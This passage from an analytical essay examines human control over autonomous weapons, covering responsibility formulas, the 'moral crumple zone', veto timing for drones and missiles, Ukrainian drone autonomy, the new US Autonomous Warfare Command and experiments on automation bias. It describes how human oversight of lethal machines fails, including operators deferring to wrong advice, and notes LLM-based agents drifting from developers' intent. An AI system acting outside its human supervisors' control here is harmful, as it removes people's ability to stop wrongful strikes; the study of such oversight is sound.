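### What the model assumes

The operator in these calculations is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is. Conditions are stable, so nobody learns or gets tired, and the enemy doesn't change tactics. The person and the machine also observe unrelated features of the object. This assumption favors the operator, who in practice may be looking at the same video as the software.

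The model also leaves out time, and the two arrangements differ when time is short. Suppose an operator would approve 70% of recommendations but has time to judge only half of them. With the operator in the loop, the unjudged recommendations lapse, so the weapon strikes 35% of the recommended objects. With the operator on the loop, they go ahead, and it strikes 85%. The formula then gives the operator 70% responsibility in the loop and 31% on the loop, compared with 47% when there is time to judge them all. The 70% is misleading, though, because the formula counts recommendations that lapsed for lack of time as the operator's refusals.

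### Experiments with people

Real people may not behave like the ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports an experiment in which 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green square showed the machine's verdict. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the others. Every student worked with both a good machine and a poor one.

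| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly accurate except where weak students had a good machine. Those students should nearly always have followed it, but they trusted themselves too much. They reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the machine's help, while the machine alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. A second experiment with 30 other students gave almost the same result, with 43% measured against 12% predicted.

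The weak students did harm by interfering too much, which complicates the common view of an operator who approves everything. They had a fair idea of how little they were contributing, since they rated their own share at 2.5 out of 7 with the good machine and 4.3 with the poor one.

The second experiment also included a machine that was just as sensitive but called 65% of the sound items defective. The students rightly relied more on themselves with this machine, and their measured responsibility was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

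In this task, each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and the students learned after every answer whether they had been right. A drone crew may get neither that much time nor that feedback. The stakes of a strike are also much higher, since a student could lose at most two points.

### Influence is not good judgement

A high responsibility score doesn't show that an operator is useful. Suppose 70 of 100 recommendations to strike are correct and 30 are wrong. A careful operator vetoes the 30 wrong ones. A second operator vetoes 30 at random, and on average strikes 49 real targets and 21 other objects. A third vetoes 30 of the correct recommendations and follows all 30 wrong ones. If the machine labels half of all objects "target", all three operators have a responsibility score of 47%.

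The measure also doesn't account for the stakes of each decision. An operator who vetoes one recommendation in a hundred scores only 4%, even if that one target was a school. A low score may therefore mean that the operator approves recommendations without scrutiny, or that the machine is very good and the operator intervenes when it matters. An army would have to find out what was at the places it struck and the places it spared to tell which. The formula works best as a warning at the bottom of the scale, because an operator who never vetoes anything has demonstrably had no influence on which recommendations became strikes.

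Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, deal with part of this problem by scoring single events in two ways. One score is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the final estimate with what the person would have believed from the machine alone and from personal observation alone. The other is how reasonable the action was:

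reasonableness = e^(value of the chosen action) ÷ e^(value of the best action)

In one example, the machine raises an alarm that, on the machine's evidence alone, has a 72% chance of being genuine. The person's own observation alone would put the chance at 1%, and the two together give 8%. By this measure, the person supplied 79% of the information, despite being the less sensitive detector. The person dismisses the alarm, which turns out to be genuine. The decision still scores 1, the maximum, because it was the best choice on the evidence. By the same reasoning, a veto that lets a rocket launcher escape may have been correct.

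Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. Approving the 69% truck in the earlier example was worth −2.08 and refusing was worth 0, so approval would score e^−2.08, or about 0.12. If the army multiplied all its values by ten, its priorities would stay the same, but the score would be practically zero. An investigator can use the measure to check whether an operator made the best choice, but the exact value of a score below 1 means little.

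### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person partly protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In the ResQu paper, Douer and Meyer warn that an operator with a formal veto and almost no causal responsibility may end up in this position, bearing legal liability and guilt for an outcome that would probably have been the same without their involvement.

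Experiments on blame suggest that the danger is real. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged who was responsible when an AI system or robot did something wrong. They considered a human supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, while they blamed everyone else who might be liable less. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a similar injustice, in which people blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers couldn't reasonably have avoided.

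*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which participants read about a drone pilot who could launch a strike to stop a terrorist attack, at the risk of killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk the attack. They held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching. When an artificial agent made the decision, they blamed it similarly for either choice. If commanders and the public react like this, an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to approve strikes. That would weaken the veto, and better cameras and longer decision times wouldn't fix the problem.

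Blaming the operator for a system's failures can also protect bad software. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" makes AI systems look safe even when no one has shown what the human achieves. An army that counts on the operator to catch mistakes may buy a detector it would otherwise have rejected.

Moving control earlier doesn't automatically solve this, because the blame can move to another person with too little control. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a software recommendation and must answer for it, despite having neither built nor reviewed the software and being unable to fully audit it. Santoro proposes extending the distinctions that military law already makes between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who followed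 the test procedures in good faith would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored a known fault, and the same distinction would apply to the officer who bought the system.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but all of these people could act in good faith and the drone could still hit a school. The same can happen when a person misreads a scene. A software fault, however, can recur across many drones before anyone corrects it, so a finding that nobody was negligent is little comfort unless it also leads to a repair.

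### What changes after launch

The main objection to relying on advance control is that the people who set the limits can't see the scene in which the weapon will strike. Just Security calls commanders' limits potentially more effective than last-minute interventions, but accepts that commanders rarely know in full how the environment may change. An autonomous weapon strikes when sensor data match a general target profile, rather than when a person chooses a particular target (ICRC, 2026).

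A planner's knowledge of an area goes out of date, as an operator's approval does, but over a longer time. Suppose a planner checks a spot in open country, finds it empty and sends a drone that strikes an hour later. If someone has a 0.05% chance of arriving each second, the chance that somebody has arrived by the time of the strike is 1 − 0.9995³⁶⁰⁰, or 83%. An area limit based on an hour-old check therefore offers little protection unless something keeps people out.

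In practice, the limits may also be very loose. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the maker of the drones that struck the field near Bakhmut said that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Such a limit protects only people outside the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also reports that machines of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from ICRAC, a committee of academics who campaign for arms control, sets a higher standard. Ideally, a commander or operator has full awareness of the target area during the attack and can react to anything that has changed since the planning. One example is a man firing a rifle who looks like a hostile target until someone checks his surroundings and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. A planner could hardly have written a rule for this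 case, but an operator might also misjudge it, because twelve seconds of zoomed-in video may not show the goats.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, by the algorithm-auditing firm BABL AI, rejects the idea that judgement during development and testing can replace judgement in use. Its argument concerns agents built on language models, whose reasoning and changing memory can lead them far from what their developers or commanders intended. The argument applies less to the simple detector on a small drone, which testers can at least run on thousands of pictures. Even so, Ramos points out that enemies in ground combat disguise themselves among rubble and civilians, so the test conditions may not last long once the fighting starts.

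Few of the institutions that recommend advance limits treat them as a replacement for someone who can intervene. ICRC (2022) combines its limits with effective supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation". These institutions disagree with Santoro mostly about whether advance limits or the ability to intervene should matter more, and that depends on the weapon. When a drone makes a seven-second dive without a link, advance limits are the only human control, so they need to be narrow. When a Reaper circles for hours with a working link, relying on the morning's plan is much harder to justify.

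Some changes after launch have nothing to do with recognising targets. Suppose a commander sends out a drone at one o'clock with permission to hit army trucks on a certain road until four, and a ceasefire begins at two. The trucks are still army trucks, the road is still inside the permitted area and the software is working correctly. Somebody has to be able to call the drone back, which requires a working link and news of the ceasefire but not a view of the road.

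## The case that slow human judgement is the greater danger

An operator can take a few minutes to call a drone back after a ceasefire without doing much harm, but has far less time to defend a power station against thirty attack drones that are one minute away. If the operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, there is time for twelve. If each shot has an 80% chance of success, the defence destroys about ten drones and twenty get through. A machine that fires at all thirty unless somebody stops it destroys about 24, and six get through. Some people consider slow human judgement the greater danger because, as these invented numbers show, requiring a person to approve each shot can let more drones through even when the operator makes no mistake.

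### What delay costs

The most familiar danger of delay is that the target escapes or carries out its attack. The army can look again tomorrow for a supply truck that gets away, but it can't undo a missile strike on a power station. In the earlier calculation, taking another look at an ordinary truck was nearly always worth the time, while waiting to strike a possible car bomb stopped being worthwhile once it was likely enough to go off. Treating the two losses alike makes hunting trucks seem as urgent as self-defence.

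An approval can go out of date during a delay, so slow judgement can kill civilians as well as let enemies escape. This danger is easy to overlook because a slow check looks cautious. If a commander takes thirty seconds to authorise a strike after the operator has found the road clear, and nobody keeps watching, the strike may kill a bystander who arrived in the meantime.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites research on how soldiers tell friend from foe. Identification became significantly less effective when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. ARI treats ten seconds as the point past which a pause before firing has real costs. That goes further than the research supports, because the research concerns late information, and an operator who pauses while watching live video keeps getting new information.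 The finding is a better argument for shortening the time between the operator's last look and the impact, which an army can do without removing the operator.

### How long a person needs after a change

Even with live video, the operator needs time to notice a change and work out what it means. ARI describes three levels of situational awareness, each depending on the one before: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. On the road, the operator has to see a second vehicle, recognise it as a bus, and realise that the truck is about to stop beside it.

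Research on weapons operators is limited, so ARI takes its timings from studies of drivers who resume control from an automated car. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimally effective understanding of the situation. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less and less. The comparison with drones is loose. A driver sees the whole road directly, while a drone operator sees a narrow image that may be a second old. But an operator who is already watching the truck may need less time than a driver who has just looked up from a phone.

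These times leave little room for a late veto with the weapons in the opening scene. The Reaper's crew needs five to nine seconds, including the satellite delay. If the crew can divert the missile only during the first half of its 25-second flight, it can respond only to changes that happen very early in the flight. The figures for the small drone assume a working link with no noticeable delay and leave out the time the drone needs to swerve.

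| Weapon | Changes an operator can respond to, needing 3 s | Needing 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, 25-second flight | in the first 7.5 s | in the first 3.5 s |
| Small drone, 9-second dive | in the first 6 s | in the first 2 s |
| Small drone, 5-second dive | in the first 2 s | none |

If the crew needs seven seconds to react and a bystander has the 0.5% chance given earlier of arriving each second, there is about a 10% chance that one will arrive too late in the missile's flight for the crew to react. This is a good argument against relying on a late veto, but it doesn't show that the machine should go ahead, since the crew could also use a weapon with a shorter flight or decline to fire near houses.

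### What Ukraine's drones do alone

Ukraine offers the best evidence for letting machines proceed, because its forces use a huge number of drones and Russia jams many of their links. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes. That figure covers all drones, most of which a person flies or directs. According to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief on Ukrainian practice, full autonomy remains rare. Software mostly helps a drone navigate through jamming, avoid collisions or fly the last stretch to its target (terminal guidance).

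A drone with terminal guidance, such as the Hornet, can finish its dive after a jammer has cut the link, but the operator can no longer veto the strike. If commanders insisted on a working veto until impact, the drone would have to break off whenever it lost its link, and the enemy could protect any truck by fitting it with a jammer. For these strikes, commanders must either accept that the operator's final decision comes before the link is lost or give up the strike.

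The size of the improvement from terminal guidance is less certain. CSIS's earlier study of AI on Ukrainian drones put the success rate at 10–20% under manual control and around 70–80% with autonomous navigation. On those figures, a unit needs five to ten drones for each hit without the software and fewer than two with it. "Success" here means hitting the target, whether or not the operator was right to pick it. The ranges look like broad estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial, and conditions at the front have changed since 2025. Ukraine does not appear to have published an official success rate or the number of its drones that use terminal guidance.

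Some drones also avoid jamming while keeping the operator in control. They trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cabled drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can still call off the attack in the final seconds, which weakens the claim that modern warfare has made the late veto impossible. But a drone can hardly trail a cable over the Hornet's full range, and somebody has to launch a cabled drone from within a cable's length of its target.

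Operating drones close to the front is very dangerous. The Cipher Brief reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, has attacked Ukrainian forces well behind the front line since 2024. One brigade said it had lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. That week was surely exceptional, but wounded soldiers now wait 24 to 72 hours for evacuation, and front-line units are only 50–60% staffed. When human approval requires an operator within reach of enemy drones, insisting on it can get that operator killed.

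These losses are a strong reason to move operators away from the front, but a weaker reason to remove them from the decision. Fedorov's near-term goal was to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate aim. An operator in Lviv can refuse a strike as well as one in a trench can, if the link works. A person at a safe distance can therefore choose the truck, and terminal guidance can fly the drone the last few hundred metres. This arrangement gives Ukraine much of the protection without leaving the choice of target to software. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents the problem as one of balancing survival, autonomy and ethics.

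Ukraine also has software, the Avengers platform, that searches drone and camera images for targets. It can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every fifty seconds. Ukrainian officials describe it as a filter, and people still check the targets and allocate the weapons. The Cipher Brief warns that tired analysts may simply approve whatever the software finds. The 12,000 figure doesn't measure how many detections were correct.

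The Octopus, an interceptor drone, is the clearest Ukrainian example of a machine that acts by itself. It is designed to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring approval every time can cause more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised machine fire under rules that people set beforehand.

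As of late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones, according to Zoria (2026), *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*. By early December the rate had risen to 80%, according to the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, in Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Drapatyi still called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us". Zoria reports that President Zelenskyy, describing internal Russian documents, said Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. We can't tell from the overall rate whether autonomy caused the improvement, which could also have come from more interceptors, better radar or more practice.

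The public figures come from sources with different interests:

| Claim | Who makes it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Drones make 95% of strikes | Former defence minister | How many finish the attack alone |
| 80% of jet drones shot down | Commander-in-chief | How many interceptions had no human approval |
| Terminal guidance raises success to 70–80% | CSIS, a research institute | Whether the operators picked the right targets |
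| The swarm near Bakhmut identified its own targets | The drones' maker | Whether anyone else can confirm it |

Drones that fly the last stretch to the target on their own are in use, and they probably hit much more often than drones steered by a person all the way. There is much less evidence that drones can safely choose whom to attack, and the best-known example comes from a company that sells drones.

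### Why a missile is an easier decision than a truck

Armed forces let machines fire under supervision long before the war in Ukraine. The American directive on autonomous weapons allows operator-supervised systems to select and engage targets in time-critical defence, such as protecting a base or a ship from a mass attack. The examples and times below come from ARI, and the last column describes what a person can realistically contribute in that time.

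| System | What it defends against | Time available | The person's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy, Iron Fist | Rockets and missiles fired at an armoured vehicle | Milliseconds | Deciding beforehand when to switch it on |
| C-RAM | Incoming rockets, shells and mortar bombs | Seconds from radar detection | Setting the rules and supervising |
| Aegis | Attacks on warships and what they protect | Seconds | Intervening or overriding |
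| Patriot | Aircraft and missiles | Seconds | Supervising and, where possible, stopping |

An approval button would be useless on Trophy, because a rocket-propelled grenade would hit the vehicle before the crew understood that anyone had fired it. The crew still makes an important decision when it switches the system on, since the system may endanger infantry walking beside the vehicle when it fires.

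Firing by mistake usually does less harm in this kind of defence than in hunting. Nobody is aboard a missile or an attack drone, so destroying one by mistake does not kill a crew. A missile also can't surrender or turn out to belong to a civilian. Its speed and path are much better evidence of a threat than the outline of a pickup, because few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at several hundred kilometres an hour, so a high proportion of the objects that do are real targets. And if the machine wrongly holds fire, people may die within seconds.

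Suppose a mistaken interception does 1 unit of harm, through a wasted interceptor and some falling debris, while stopping a real missile prevents 20 units. Under the formula for the decision threshold, the defence should then fire if there is more than about a 5% chance that the object is a missile, compared with a threshold of 90% for the truck in the earlier example.

The threshold is higher when crewed aircraft are nearby. If the harm assigned to a mistaken shot rises to 1,000 because the object might be an airliner, the threshold rises to 98%, even though the machine and the time available are the same. Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft, so a weapon's defensive purpose does not make it safe. The case for speed is strongest in airspace that commanders have closed to friendly and civilian flights.

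Hunting drones rarely have these advantages. Suppose the thirty objects in the opening example were vehicles on a road that the machine recommended striking, each with the earlier 69% chance of being a real target. The operator again has time to judge twelve. If the machine struck the other eighteen without approval, it would hit five or six harmless vehicles on average. It would kill the people in them to stop some trucks from getting away, whereas letting the machine proceed against drones saved the power station from about fourteen hits.

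### The American Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is building a command around autonomous weapons, but its public case for speed is mostly about buying them faster. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have "service-like authorities" and that Hegseth took from Ukraine the lesson that armed forces need a system built to adapt. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". That process is acquisition, which takes months or years, and an army could shorten it drastically while still giving an operator two minutes to look at a truck.

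Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, issued a one-page memo on 30 November. Its stated mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Neither the mission statement nor the milestones that Vincent lists mention human approval of strikes. The milestones cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation.

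This silence doesn't mean the new command may remove the operator. The 2023 directive still applies, including its senior review of autonomous weapons, although The Cipher Brief reports that critics fear the speed of machine warfare could remove that safeguard. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 also requires AI systems to be controllable, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. This is weaker protection than approval beforehand, because a supervisor who switches a drone off after its first wrongful strike might satisfy that description. Congress may add a stronger protection. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

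Fast procurement can affect strikes because it may leave less time for testing. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises an open letter in which the project's leaders wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". But they intend to measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working solution. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons in battle whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, told Turse that the command's purpose was to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need". The argument for letting a machine proceed depends on the machine's error rates, and if an army first measures those rates in combat, it can't know beforehand whether the argument holds.

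### When speed makes things worse

Soldiers also doubt the value of speed for its own sake. The introduction to the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that "speed absent judgment creates strategic risk". One reason is that a faster system can make more wrongful strikes before anyone notices a fault. If 5% of strikes are wrong and the army takes three hours to notice and switch the software off, a system making ten strikes an hour will have made one or two wrongful strikes, and one making a hundred an hour about fifteen.

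Supporters of speed could point out that if the error rate stays at 5%, an army with 200 drones will make ten mistakes whether it uses them in a day or in a month. But over a month, somebody can investigate the first wrongful strike and correct the software or the rules before the next. An army that strikes fast loses that chance, so it needs better testing beforehand to be equally safe.

Time pressure is also often a result of the attacker's choices. Reviewing Avengers' 12,000 weekly detections at two minutes each would take ten analysts forty hours apiece. If an army assigns only two, it has chosen to rush them. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that military staffs are too slow, and that AI can cut their decisions from days to minutes. If so, the army could use a few of the minutes it saves to check the target, and operators would not need to be so rushed.

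An attacker hunting supply trucks can usually slow down, but a defender facing incoming missiles can't. Even an attacker may lose the advantage if the enemy's weapons react faster. ARI accepts this problem but still proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences against incoming projectiles.

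A five-second minimum would at least prevent an operator from approving a strike before taking in the picture, but it would not ensure that the approval was sound. By ARI's own account, people's understanding of what is on the screen keeps improving until about seven seconds. Finding out from somebody on the ground whether a truck belongs to a farmer takes longer. The minimum could even make operators' checks worse if armies came to treat it as the normal time for a decision.

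The machine can also fail when the scene changes quickly. Terminal guidance reacts faster than any pilot when a truck swerves, but it doesn't reassess whether to hit the truck. If the truck pulls up beside a bus, the drone may stay locked on and kill the passengers. If smoke hides the truck for a second, the software may lock onto a similar one when the smoke clears. A person might be too slow to prevent either mistake, but the machine's quick reactions don't prevent them unless someone has also built it to recognise what has changed.

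Designers could also use the machine's speed to call off strikes. Suppose a drone's software broke off the dive whenever it detected a bus or a group of people close to the truck. Some of these would be false alarms, but the cheapest one-way drones cost about $400, according to The Cipher Brief, and losing one is usually a much smaller mistake than hitting a bus. The software would miss some bystanders, so it couldn't replace the checks before the dive. But when a person can't react in seven seconds, letting the machine call off a strike is easier to defend than letting it decide to attack.

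### Missions for which the case holds

The Cipher Brief recommends supervised autonomy for defence against large, fast attacks, and human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions. This division is sensible, but it leaves out fast strikes in which a mistake would kill civilians. For those, it matters a great deal who picked the target and how much can change before impact.

| Mission | Should the machine proceed if a person is too slow? |
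|---|---|
| Stopping missiles, shells or drones in closed airspace | Yes, under supervision and tested rules |
| The same defence near crewed aircraft | Only with reliable identification and a usable override |
| The last seconds of a dive at a truck a person picked | Usually, if the dive is short and the surroundings are clear |
| Finding and striking vehicles on a road | No, unless the place and time leave almost no civilians there |
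| Finding and striking people | No |

The case for striking without waiting for human judgement is weaker when the target is a person, because a camera can establish little about them. A tank is military by nature, but a person with a rifle may be surrendering, wounded or guarding livestock. That person will seldom do enough harm in the next few seconds to justify a strike before anyone has looked. The danger is much more urgent when a gunman is already firing at a soldier, but the soldier then usually knows more about the gunman than the drone's camera can show.

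The possible car bomb is a harder case, because either waiting or striking by mistake may kill many people. If the car is driving at a checkpoint, the soldiers there may have ten seconds, and an operator needs perhaps seven of them to understand what is happening. A commander could let a machine fire in the remaining seconds, but would first have to know how often ordinary drivers approach too fast because they are frightened or lost, or because their brakes are bad. Barriers and a longer approach road would give everyone more time.

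## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Each view of the veto depends on an assumption about how people respond to a machine's bad advice. If operators notice most wrong recommendations, the veto can save lives even when time is short. If they approve nearly everything, people have to exercise control earlier. If they often refuse good recommendations, they may do little more than slow the weapon down. Researchers have tested this on cadets, students, pathologists and members of the public. In some experiments people gave up about one correct answer in ten after wrong advice, and in others about two in three. Much of that difference comes from the tasks the researchers chose.

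### Counting the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. An operator can avoid the first by vetoing every recommendation, or the second by approving every one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, gives a stricter standard, under which people have to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which an operator who vetoes at random does not do.

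Most of the experiments use a similar procedure, in which a participant looks at a picture, gives an answer, sees the machine's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. A change is good evidence that the advice had an effect, but an unchanged answer is much harder to interpret. A participant whose answer was already right and who then gets correct advice has no reason to change it, whether that person trusts the machine, ignores it or never read the advice.

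A yes-or-no answer can also hide partial trust. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a truck is armed, the machine puts it at 90%, and the operator settles on 30%. The advice has tripled the estimate, but the operator's answer to "is it armed?" is still no. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use a finer measure called the weight of advice:

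weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

= (30 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) = 0.25

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it completely. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, and saw the right answer after every attempt. The most common strategy was to average their own estimate with the machine's. Averaging works well for percentages, but not for an operator's choice between firing and not firing.

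### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on both studies, also presented the Pentagon's 2023 directive.

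Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, using a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. After five practice pictures with feedback and no time limit, they saw ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to it. The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones a feature was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice against the guide.

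The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials. These figures suggest that people are far more likely to trust AI advice too little than too much.

The denominators change that impression, because the 516 cadet trials and 1,592 civilian trials appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. About half of these trials should be left out of the automation bias rate, since the advice was right and participants could not have been misled by it. In some of the remaining trials, participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI recommended it, so they had no correct answer to give up.

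| Trials counted | Cadets who switched to a wrong answer | Civilians who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 20 of 516 (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) |
| Only rounds with wrong advice | 20 of about 258 (8%) | 143 of about 796 (18%) |
| Only wrong advice after a right first answer | about 10% | about 35% |

The figures in the middle row are consistent with the researchers' statistical model of the wrong-advice trials, which gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The bottom row is a rough estimate that assumes people were as accurate as in the practice rounds, when cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%. If the civilians improved with practice and got 70% right, their figure would be about 26%. The bottom row matters most for an operator because it estimates how often someone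 who has correctly recognised a harmless truck would follow the red box anyway.

The 45% figure needs even more correction. Cadets kept their answers in 229 of roughly 258 rounds with correct advice. If they were right at first in 77% of those 258 rounds, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of the 229. They were wrong at first in only about 59 rounds, and they took the AI's advice in 29 of these, or about half. By this estimate, most of the "aversion" was agreement. Kahn and colleagues accept that a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. The nearly equal figures for cadets and civilians may therefore hide a real difference in how well the two groups used good advice.

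It is less clear why the cadets resisted bad advice better. Kahn and colleagues suggest military education and training with AI as the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. On the five practice pictures, the civilians did barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has little reason to reject a second opinion. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

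Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" rather than as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Considering how well a system has been tested is a good habit, but it didn't help here because both advisers were wrong equally often. An operator who hears that the software passed its tests could likewise trust it too much after the drone has moved to snow or jungle where nobody tested it.

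In the full survey of 9,000 people, those with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most often, after 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a sign that people with a little knowledge of AI overestimate it, while experts judge it better. But their main measure counts every switch, including those that corrected a mistake, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more automation bias. People who got every practice picture right switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

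### Random advice in a simulated drone mission

An older experiment, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), gave much more alarming results. In it, 135 students played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, the students answered again, and then they chose whether to fire. The students didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

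When the robot disagreed, the students reversed 58.3% of their identifications. Their accuracy had been 72.1% before the advice, and in these cases it fell to 53.8%. In a second experiment with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of identifications after a disagreement, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. This was worse than guessing, because the participants' first answers were usually right and a robot that disagreed was therefore usually wrong. They also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions about whether to fire. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed 67.9% of identifications with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that answered in a text box, so a red box on a screen might be nearly as persuasive.

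These reversals made some sense given what participants believed about the robot. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes. When the two disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right, so switching doesn't change the person's chance of being right. If the person thinks the robot is better, switching is the sensible choice. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they never learned which answers were right, so they had no way to discover that it was guessing. Their main error was to overrate the robot. Drone crews could easily overrate a machine in the same way if they never find out what was in the trucks they spared.

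The experiment didn't test haste, although it is often relevant to arguments about it. The eight pictures went by quickly, but the final picture stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. Extra time couldn't help much, because the symbol was gone and participants had only their memory to go on. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

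People were less likely to follow advice to reverse their identification if they had first thought the target was a civilian than if they had thought it was an enemy. If real crews share this reluctance, they will catch more of the machine's wrongful recommendations to attack than the overall reversal rates suggest, but they will also let some real targets go.

### Advice about whose lives count

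Participants in that experiment had not worked with the robot before. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, helped with tasks such as checking targets.

At the end, the cadets faced an invented war dilemma with five options. These ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with four million. After the cadets chose, the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answers, and the rates were almost the same with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended protecting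 civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer.

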